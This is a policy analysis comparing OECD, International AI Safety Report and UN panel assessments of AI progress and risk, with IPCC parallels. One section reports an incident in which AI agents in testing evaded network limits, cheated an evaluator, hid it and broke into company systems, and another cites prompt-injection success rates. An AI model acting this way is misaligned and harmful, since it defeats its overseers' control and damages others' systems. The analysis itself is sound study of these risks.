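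The Safety Report's estimate of algorithmic progress also has a wide range. Its central figure is roughly a threefold improvement a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold over five years. The low estimate for algorithms would give 100,000-fold growth over the same period, and the high estimate 24 million-fold.

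One passage in the report badly understates how much better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It says that if algorithms improve at the top of the estimated range, developers could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That rate, six times a year, would give a 100-fold reduction in under three years and a nearly 8,000-fold reduction in five. Even the lowest estimate would give a 32-fold reduction in five years. A regulator who relied on that passage would expect powerful AI to remain limited to a few rich companies for much longer than the report's own figures imply.

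Data is the input closest to a limit. The public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on nearly that much. Another 98-fold increase would have to come from sources such as video, or from text written by AI systems. Such synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming because software can discard the wrong answers. In subjects without a reliable check, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. The growth in training data is therefore a better reason to expect fast progress in coding than in fields such as legal advice.

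### What a 30-minute horizon becomes

Bengio and colleagues also make an extrapolation of their own. They start from an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes and assume that it keeps doubling every seven months:

h = 30 minutes × 2^(m/7)

Here m is the number of months since December 2025, the report's evidence cutoff. The formula gives 5.4 hours for December 2027, which matches the report's prediction of hours-long projects by 2027–2028. For January 2030 it gives 64 hours, or eight working days, so the report's "days" is a fair description. By December 2030 it gives 190 hours, more than a working month, so "days" is an understatement.

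The seven-month doubling time is a larger problem. The table shows the same calculation with METR's two later estimates, assuming that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon in December 2030 | In full-time human work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 190 hours | About 5 weeks |
| 131 days (January 2026 estimate) | 7,900 hours | About 4 years |
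| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 52,000 hours | About 26 years |

The last row is hard to take literally, because Hobbs and colleagues stop their own projections at 730 hours, beyond which they doubt the measure is useful. But the table still shows that the choice of doubling time affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation.

There was already evidence that the long-run rate was too slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of benchmark results to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. The rates in the two official documents were averages over the years before and after the acceleration.

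Progress has outpaced the Safety Report's forecast. Its formula put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half in November 2026. METR's figure for that month was a working week at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it was about seven to ten hours, and the hours-long projects arrived at least a year earlier than forecast.

### What the forecasters expected

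One advantage of forecasts over scenarios is that they can be proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027 and a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030. GPT-5 had reached about 25%. That score may not be the right starting point for the forecast, however. The Safety Report describes the forecast as covering undergraduate-level problems, but classes most of the benchmark as graduate-level or harder.

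The AI-assisted proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, were much harder than anything in the benchmark. They are not directly comparable to benchmark scores, because researchers guided some of that work and could use far more computing power on it than on a single question. Even so, the forecast of an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027 now looks much too cautious.

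In a pilot study, forecasters also estimated the chance that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, people who are unusually good at predicting events of all kinds.

When the pilot's forecasters were asked to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimates rose to 18%. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the specialists' estimate was already above 18%. Bengio and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how the organisers selected them or how anyone would measure six years' worth of progress. The difference between 8% and 20% could be a real disagreement between two kinds of expert or the result of a small sample.

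Compressing six years of progress into two means tripling the pace. By METR's measure, the time horizon doubled every seven months in roughly the baseline period and every 3.6 months by late 2026, so the pace has nearly doubled. For the pace to triple, the time horizon would have to double every 2.3 months.

Evidence from inside one company points to a similar figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Newsroom America reports the result as a possible factor of two. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Still, if the pace has already doubled, the superforecasters' 8% looks low.

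### Which scenario fits the evidence

The OECD's rules can be used to calculate what each scenario predicts for November 2026, starting from GPT-5's horizon in October 2025.

| | 50% time horizon for software, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | At most 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | About 7 hours |
| Progress continues | About 8 hours |
| Progress accelerates | About 9 hours |
| METR's measurement | About 40 hours |

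The measured value is far above all four projections. It nearly equals the two days (48 hours) that the OECD expected in mid-2030 if progress slowed. On the accelerating path, AI would not have reached 40 hours until about November 2027.

The stalling scenario looked doubtful even before the OECD published it. In January 2026, the leading model's time horizon was already about five hours, slightly above the level at which the scenario assumes progress will stop. The following month's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was above that level.

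Measurement error can't account for the gap, although the full title of the November study by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, a factor of 2.3, would only reduce 40 hours to about 17, still nearly twice the figure for the accelerating scenario.

A stronger objection is that software is only one kind of work. Hong and Naam found that AI does much worse on real work than on tests. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November study also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. These results fit quite well with the OECD's "narrow tool" variant, in which AI improves at coding and mathematics but little elsewhere. The OECD treats that variant as a form of stalling, so the choice of scenario depends heavily on which abilities one counts.

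On balance, the evidence favours "progress continues", probably in its digital-only variant. AI has improved faster at coding and mathematics than that scenario requires, but its weak results on open-ended work make it too early to say that it is on the way to matching people at most mental tasks. Slower progress remains possible. Hobbs and colleagues expected the compute for training models to reason, which had been growing tenfold a year, to reach the limit of all available training compute in 2026. METR's figures show no slowdown so far, but one could still appear in 2027, and it would begin from a much higher level than the OECD assumed.

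The British government had already dropped the idea of a complete stall. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, has five scenarios in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Even in the slowest scenarios, AI is better than humans at a minority of mental tasks, and one of the report's main findings is that capabilities will continue to increase.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

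Hobbs and colleagues attached no probabilities to the four scenarios because they thought the uncertainty too great, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. But when asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described abilities that matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", although all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The Safety Report's summary omits this and presents the four scenarios without suggesting that any is more likely.

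The Government Office for Science also declines to estimate likelihoods, and it makes the best case against estimating them. It distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where they don't even know the full range of outcomes. Officials can use scenarios to test whether a policy would work in very different futures. For instance, training more staff to evaluate AI systems will probably help a ministry whether progress slows or accelerates, so the ministry doesn't need to know which is more likely. Probabilities could even do harm if they led officials to prepare only for the most likely future.

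Many decisions cost money and bring benefits in only one scenario. Suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and would prevent €10 billion of damage, but only if progress triples in pace. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%, so a minister would buy it based on the AI specialists' estimate of 20% but not on the superforecasters' 8%. The forecasts don't settle the decision, but they let the minister see that the disagreement is about how likely that scenario is. With four scenarios and no probabilities, the minister has to guess, and many people will assume that each has a one-in-four chance.

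Probabilities also make mistakes visible. Seven weeks after forecasting the time horizon for the end of 2026, Cotra wrote publicly that the forecast already felt much too conservative because of one new model. A set of scenarios that ranges from a plateau to superintelligence can hardly be wrong, so nothing forces a revision.

The OECD could keep its scenarios and publish each expert's probabilities beside them. It would also need to repeat the exercise often. The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and within four months one of its four scenarios was no longer possible for software.

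## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Bengio's team narrowed the second Safety Report to emerging risks and suggested that a new United Nations panel could cover AI's broader social effects. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Every UN member state had a say in creating the panel, so it is a useful comparison with projects backed by a few dozen governments.

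### How the UN chose 40 experts

In September 2024, a UN advisory body proposed the panel, modeling it on the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, governments promised that month to set up the panel, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states at which the panel presents its findings.

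The panel must publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs when it sees a need. This mandate is wider than the one in the Bletchley statement, which covered only capabilities and risks. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and must leave out military AI.

Governments disagreed about who should control the panel. According to CSIS, many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it, while Western countries mostly wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The outcome gave each side something. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, after a selection that covered 140 countries. But the members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and have promised not to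 take instructions from any government.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and countries as small as Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one.

The American government has been the most openly hostile to UN work on AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day. But it sent a White House adviser to speak at the first session in Geneva in July 2026. China strongly supports the UN process and has warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS sees this support partly as an attempt to weaken American leadership. China is also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 29 countries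 signed the agreement to establish it. Two American and two Chinese scientists still put their names to the same UN report, which their governments would probably not have done.

### What the first report measures

The panel first met in March 2026. On 1 July, after a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report. The findings fall into seven domains:

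- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, technical systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Most of the figures on capabilities and inputs come from a few research groups. Epoch AI supplied the spending figures and most of the benchmark scores, METR the time horizons, and Stanford's AI Index the count of notable models.

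| Indicator | Earlier figure | Latest figure in the July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (16 months earlier) | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% (2023) | About 95% |
| FrontierMath (without its hardest tier) | 19% (January 2025) | 88% |
| Time horizon for software tasks | None given | Doubles every four to seven months |
| Spending by the largest cloud companies | About $150 billion (2023) | $770 billion (projected for 2026) |
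| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | None given | United States 75%, China 15% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | None given | United States 59, China 35, rest of the world 13 |

The FrontierMath score of 88% already exceeds a forecast in the second Safety Report, in which experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030. The score excludes the benchmark's hardest problems, which Epoch AI scores separately. But the Safety Report describes the forecast as covering undergraduate-level problems, which are among the easier ones.

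The United States' lead looks much larger when measured by inputs than by outputs. In the last two rows, the country has 75% of the computing power but produced 55% of the notable models.

The panel presents the time horizon figures less carefully. It gives no success rate for them. It also says in a chart title that the horizon has been doubling "almost 50% faster" since October 2024, but the chart's doubling times, 6.6 months before and 4.6 months after, work out to 43% faster. By November, METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months was already outside the panel's range.

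As in the Safety Report, few of the risk indicators measure harm directly. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. In another study, hidden instructions led coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The figures on children come closer to measuring harm. UNICEF estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

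### Shared sources

Epoch AI and METR also supply some of the Safety Report's most important figures, so agreement between the two reports is only weak evidence that either is right. In some places the panel's source is the Safety Report itself, including for the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and for the evidence dilemma. The panel also repeats the first edition's comparison of AI agents with experts at AI research, but warns that systems have improved since then.

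The panel reviewed other people's research and did not repeat their measurements, so any error in METR's time horizons would appear in both reports. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, therefore overstated the panel's work when he said, in a United Nations press release, that the realities in the report are now "independently verified".

### The subjects that the Safety Report dropped

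The panel covers five of the six risks that the second Safety Report left out: bias, privacy, the environment, market concentration and the global divide. It mentions the sixth, copyright, only in passing.

The best new material concerns the Global South. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It also notes that most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, so their results may not apply where most of the world's workers live. One example involves Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", a dangerous error that English benchmarks would not have revealed.

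The panel discusses AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and its emissions and electronic waste, but gives no figures for any of them. The first Safety Report at least included a projection of AI's electricity use. The panel correctly explains that standard reporting is lacking, but it could still have given estimates with a warning.

The wider mandate also covers evidence on benefits. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had worked without AI, so practice scores were a poor indicator of learning.

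Some of the evidence is weaker. The panel reports that a health assistant in a "national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy and beat a foreign rival. The source is a trade magazine article about a product based on GigaChat, a Russian model, but the panel's text does not name the product or the country. The panel had more than three months to work and could have looked for a better source.

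According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The text does not always follow that rule. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers and governments. It should be especially careful about promoting the UN because it is a UN body.

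Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that official definitions since 2019 have gradually obscured the people who design AI, and that the panel's definition, which describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", continues the trend. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also writes that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The panel adds that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its users, which is close to what Dobbe wanted from the first Safety Report.

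### The Hugging Face break-in

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief deals with a single event. By its account, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

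The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents therefore does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

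The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent checks, but made no recommendations. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

The brief appeared two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. The OECD's monitor recorded the attack within days, but two months is fast for a scientific review. The panel saved some time by publishing an unedited version, which came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

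### What one incident can show

The OECD monitor's entry from 21 July attributes the attack to a "malfunction during testing" and assigns it to a category of harm. That is enough to count and compare incidents for a trend indicator, but it doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did. In a brief on this incident, the panel could examine how training might reward cheating, which would help a developer prevent a repeat.

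However, one case can't show how often such incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. That requires many cases and a measure of exposure, as in Anthropic's review of its own tests. News coverage can blur the difference between a single incident and a trend. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story about one incident, begins with the panel's warning that existing protections are "unravelling", a word that describes a trend. The panel had used that word in its own press release.

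The evidence on this case is also limited. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an investigation by METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to look for every root cause.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question why the panel chose this incident and why it treated the case mainly as a problem with the model. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the fixed goal and weak rules the company gave them, and that the law should hold the company liable. They also object to describing agents as making a "sacrifice" for their group, because the text an agent writes may not reveal any intention.

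The warning about intentions is sensible, since a model's written reasoning can be misleading, but we can establish that the break-in happened without knowing what the agents intended. The two explanations are more compatible than the critics suggest. A system that pursues its assigned goal in ways its makers did not want is a standard example of misalignment, and its makers can still be liable for the damage. The panel did discuss liability, though it emphasised the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they complain that the brief concentrates on technical matters, since a government can require better security without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

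### Legitimacy and duplication

The main argument for the UN panel is who takes part in it. Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. That matters to the many governments that the OECD.AI Index leaves out. A minister in Senegal or Pakistan can cite a report that a scientist from the same country helped write. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape how the world governs AI.

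Despite the UN's universal membership, the American government opposes global governance of AI, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The panel's independence also depends partly on outside money. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so a few withdrawals could weaken the panel.

The concern about duplication is strongest for AI capabilities. Bengio leads both reports, and both use data from Epoch AI and METR and warn that safeguards are falling behind. Participants in the same discussion saw the two reports converging on risks such as job losses and biological weapons. Some of that agreement reflects good evidence, but some was inevitable because the same person led both projects. The duplication also takes up the time of experts who could be updating the Safety Report.

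The panel could easily reduce the duplication by citing the Safety Report for test scores and time horizons and concentrating on subjects where it adds more, such as how well AI works in neglected languages and how much electricity and water AI uses. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel would serve both priorities by measuring which countries can test and adapt AI systems for themselves. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

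## How mandates and consensus shape the choice of indicators

The OECD, Bengio's team and the UN panel can all draw on much the same evidence, but they report different things. The OECD scores countries on research and skills and has no indicator for loss of control. The International AI Safety Report covers loss of control at length but has excluded bias and privacy since 2026, leaving them to others.

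| Project | Mandate | Who can change or block the text | Indicators reported | Indicators absent | Source of data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index and country data | 2019 Recommendation: comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment | National delegates discuss drafts; the Secretary-General publishes | Research, skills, investment, policies | What AI can do; fairness; safety | Companies, research databases, governments | Results for 2024 came out in February 2026 |
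| OECD incident monitor | The Recommendation, with definitions that delegates approved | Nobody approves single entries | Incidents and hazards in the news | Harm per use; cases the press never hears of | A news service, sorted by OpenAI models | Days, once a case is public |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | An education centre's project on future skills | Expert writers and OECD staff | Nine human-ability scales | Hacking, weapons, consciousness | Expert judgement and some benchmarks | Seven months; no sign of new ratings since |
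| OECD scenarios | Foresight work for governments | OECD staff, with comments from experts and delegates | Task lengths and ability levels in 2030 | Probabilities | Published research, interviews, METR | About four months |
| Safety Report | Bletchley statement: capabilities and risks of frontier AI | The Chair and writers decide; governments comment | Benchmarks, time horizons, compute, evidence on eight risks | Benefits; six risks dropped in 2026 | Researchers, AI companies, Epoch AI, METR | Two months after the evidence cutoff; a year between editions |
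| UN panel | General Assembly resolution: opportunities, risks and impacts, without military AI | Its 40 members | Benchmarks, compute by country, some harms and benefits | Military AI; figures for energy and water | Epoch AI, METR, Stanford, UN agencies | Two months for its first brief |

Four things could explain these differences. A mandate may include or exclude a subject. People who have to agree on a text may leave out whatever they would otherwise argue about. Authors may use existing numbers because new ones are slow and expensive to collect. Or they may choose the indicators they think matter.

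Scholars of the UN's climate panel face the same problem. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* notes that most of them attribute the panel's habits to politics, but it looks instead at the scientific difficulties the panel's authors had to solve. Both explanations often fit, so the useful cases are those where they predict different things.

### Why the Safety Report dropped six risks

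The second International AI Safety Report covered eight risks, down from 13 in the first. Both reports worked from the same Bletchley statement, so the mandate can't explain the narrower scope. A shortage of data would have led to different cuts, since electricity use and chip ownership, which were dropped, are easier to measure than most of the subjects that stayed.

The need for agreement is a more plausible explanation for leaving out bias and the environment. Dropping them might have made the text easier for the Trump administration to accept. But wide agreement usually requires covering more subjects. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University, argues that a narrow focus on advanced AI frustrates countries more worried about missing the economic benefits.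 Those countries may make up much of the world.

The Carnegie paper also recommended the division of labour that Bengio later used to justify the cut. The UN would cover a broad range of issues slowly, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The paper came out in August 2024, before the election that returned Trump to office. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, two of its 24 authors, also helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

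People close to the project were therefore discussing a narrower report well before the new administration could have asked for one. The authors' own judgement best explains the narrower scope, although the change in Washington may have made the idea more attractive.

### Why the OECD scores countries but does not rank them

The wording of the Recommendation explains the five components of the OECD.AI Index, but not why the Index has no components for the Recommendation's five principles, which cover matters such as human rights. Comparable data on the principles are scarce, and governments may also not want the OECD to grade them on human rights. Nothing published so far shows whether one or both of these reasons explain the omission.

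The OECD refuses to rank countries. Stanford ranks them openly on similar data, and its experts advised the OECD, so neither data nor expertise can explain the difference. The OECD answers to the governments it scores. Delegates discussed drafts of the Index in two committees, and the organisation generally works by consensus among its 38 members, as Pouget and colleagues note. The need for agreement therefore affected how the OECD presented the scores more than which indicators it chose.

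Funding also influences the choice of indicators, though official texts rarely discuss it. The OECD acknowledges a grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for developing the Index paper, so even a project with a clear government mandate relied partly on private funds.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The OECD's scenarios give no probabilities, but the need for international agreement may not be the reason. Britain's Government Office for Science needed no foreign government's consent for its June 2026 scenarios, and it gave no probabilities either, stating that the scenarios "are not predictions". It did need some agreement within Whitehall, because it wanted every department to use them as a shared baseline.

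Professional habit explains the lack of probabilities in the OECD paper better than government review does. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the paper, works in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, and foresight specialists mostly use scenarios to test plans. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible but don't say how likely each one is. Governments also commented on drafts of the Safety Report, which still included the Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities.

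### Why the OECD rates AI against human abilities

The OECD's education centre describes AI's abilities on scales based on human abilities, even though nobody has good tests for the top levels. If it had chosen indicators by the data available, it would have reported benchmark scores, which are plentiful. Governments had little reason to object to the results, because the scales rate machines rather than countries. The centre's task is to help schools prepare pupils for work, which explains why it chose human abilities and left out hacking.

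The strictness of the scales is a matter of judgement. The OECD describes them as a "principled and cautious framework" for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, and wants policymakers to be able to check technology leaders' claims for themselves. Caution makes sense if the main danger is company hype, but strict ratings also make it more likely that officials will notice progress too late. Relying on ratings from November 2024 adds to that risk.

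### When the wording of a mandate matters

A mandate restricts a text most when a negotiator with a veto can appeal to it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that works by consensus under a UN convention. The group's mandate refers to "lethal" systems. Most states want to drop that word from the group's working description because it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property without killing anyone. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, citing the mandate.

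Nobody has a veto of this kind over the Safety Report, so Bengio's team could read the Bletchley text broadly in one edition and narrowly in the next. The UN panel has less freedom on military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from its mandate.

### What governments can influence in the Safety Report

Governments influenced the Safety Report mostly before writing began. They asked for a review of capabilities and risks, ruled out policy recommendations and let Britain choose the Chair. As a result, the report has many figures on dangerous abilities and few on benefits.

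Mandates and consensus don't explain the errors in individual numbers, which look like ordinary mistakes by a large team in a hurry. The safety report's writers had "full discretion" over the content, in Bengio's words, and no government gains anything obvious from an inconsistent projection of training compute or a success rate that doesn't fit METR's curve.

Writers who want some 30 governments to keep nominating experts may soften a sentence before anyone objects, which would leave no trace. The only objection on record, from Ireland's nominee in 2024, was that the tone was too negative, so such pressure would probably make the text milder. Bengio's team could largely settle the question by publishing the panel's comments with the writers' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does with its reviewers' comments.

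### How the climate panel approves a number

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-studied body of this type. Its scientists write long reports, each with a summary that officials from 195 governments approve line by line. The process typically takes five to seven years. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the scientists can also veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus.

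*Changing climate change* follows one indicator, the carbon budget, through this procedure. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. At the approval meeting in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, on which the budget depends. One complaint was that a chart of the nearly linear relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature left out other greenhouse gases. Delegates reportedly left this part of the summary until last.

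The indicator survived line-by-line approval. Its authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared their chapter for it, sentence by sentence. Such approval therefore doesn't always remove a number that powerful governments dislike, but it does make authors spend effort defending it.

### Sea level and the ice that the models left out

The climate panel's best-known omission had a different cause. Its 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, breaks down the projection for the warmest scenario. Expansion of the warming water adds 28 cm and melting glaciers add 12 cm. The ice sheets subtract 3 cm, because the panel expected Antarctica to gain more ice from snowfall than Greenland would lose by melting.

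Ice sheets also slide into the sea, and between 1993 and 2003 this flow had sped up enough to add up to 0.7 mm a year to sea level. The models of the time could not simulate it, so the projections held the extra flow constant, which adds at most 7 cm in a century. If the extra flow had hypothetically doubled every 20 years instead, it would have added about 63 cm, more than everything else in the sum.

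In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blame the drive for consensus and argue that a number in a summary becomes fixed in officials' minds, whatever warnings appear elsewhere. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the top of the 2007 range was lower than in the previous report, so the uncertainty appeared to have shrunk just as new observations of the ice showed how little the models could explain. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that consensus tends to leave out "the parts that people don't agree on", which may be where the largest changes lie.

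A letter published the following January, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several statements in this account misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, interviewed ice and ozone scientists and found a cause of cautious estimates that does not involve governments. The scientists who wrote the sea-level chapter could have used the ice models with a warning, set several rough estimates side by side, or described their range as a probable lower limit. They chose the least alarming option, and several told the interviewers that it was the best judgement possible at the time.

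Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of ridicule also makes them cautious. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists often expected worse outcomes than the ones they published.

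The evidence for a general bias is mixed. From 1993 to 2006 sea level rose by 3.3 mm a year, while the panel's 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. But the panel's first report predicted more warming than later occurred. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, reviewer Alexis Berg of Harvard says that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Least drama convincingly explains how scientists handled one poorly understood process, but it is a weaker explanation of climate science as a whole.

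### Whether AI reports make the same mistake

The 2026 International AI Safety Report projected future AI progress from an older average, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. Its own Key Update of October 2025, published less than four months earlier, contained figures that imply a doubling about every four months. The report thus treated AI progress much as the climate report had treated the ice. A half-hour horizon in December 2025 would grow to 5.4 hours by December 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubled every four.

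Using a longer average is defensible because a short burst of progress may not last. Some ice experts made the same argument about the faster ice flow, which they took for temporary noise. But printing only the slower projection errs on the side of least drama. The team could have given both projections and explained what each assumed, and no government prevented them from doing so.

Most of the other official misjudgements of 2026 also underestimated progress, including the list of things AI could not do and the OECD's fastest scenario. Outsiders, who did not have to reach consensus or satisfy governments, underestimated it too. Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but METR's estimate was already about 40 hours in November. Official caution made the error larger, but most of it would have happened anyway.

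Estimates of some AI risks are also harder to check than climate projections. Tide gauges eventually show whether a sea-level projection was right, but no instrument can measure whether a new model has made a biological attack more likely, so a bias in estimates of that risk could go unnoticed for years.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, expects that an IPCC for AI would face commercial pressure towards low estimates of risk, because developers want their systems to look safe. Developers also want their systems to look capable, since that attracts customers and investors. A report that relies on company data could therefore both overstate what AI can do and understate the danger.

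### Who does the measuring

Most of the figures on AI progress in these official reports come from outside government. Epoch AI provided benchmark scores to the Safety Report and the UN panel, METR provided time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute provided forecasts to the Safety Report. Anson Ho of Epoch AI is also one of the Safety Report's writers. The OECD takes its current data on AI from partner institutions and says on its *AI Risk & Accountability* page that such trends can be useful because they are timely, even while their methods are still developing.

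Climate science has a similar problem with shared sources. Oppenheimer warned in the interview with Peck that climate models are sometimes "cousins" that share the same bias, so a narrow spread of results can give false confidence. The Safety Report and the UN panel both rely on METR, so they can share a bias in the same way.

Relying on outside trackers also leaves some of the choice of indicators to people outside government. METR built its measure mainly from software tasks because a computer can score them. Nobody has an equally good measure for nursing or diplomacy, so ministers read a great deal about progress in programming, more because of the data available than because of any mandate.

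The trackers' own publications are usually more precise than the official versions. METR gives a confidence interval for each model and publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, while the UN panel repeated the doubling time without a success rate. METR's review of company safety frameworks records how many companies state when they would halt development, while the Safety Report team's highlights only count the companies that have a framework. Epoch AI had also reported the acceleration that the official projections omitted by using an average rate.

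A minister who read only these trackers would still miss a lot. METR has no figures on deepfake victims or on machine translation into Tigrinya, and Epoch AI's index can't show whether young workers are losing jobs. The official reports are less precise than the trackers, but they bring together evidence on a broader range of topics, including these, and assess how strong it is.

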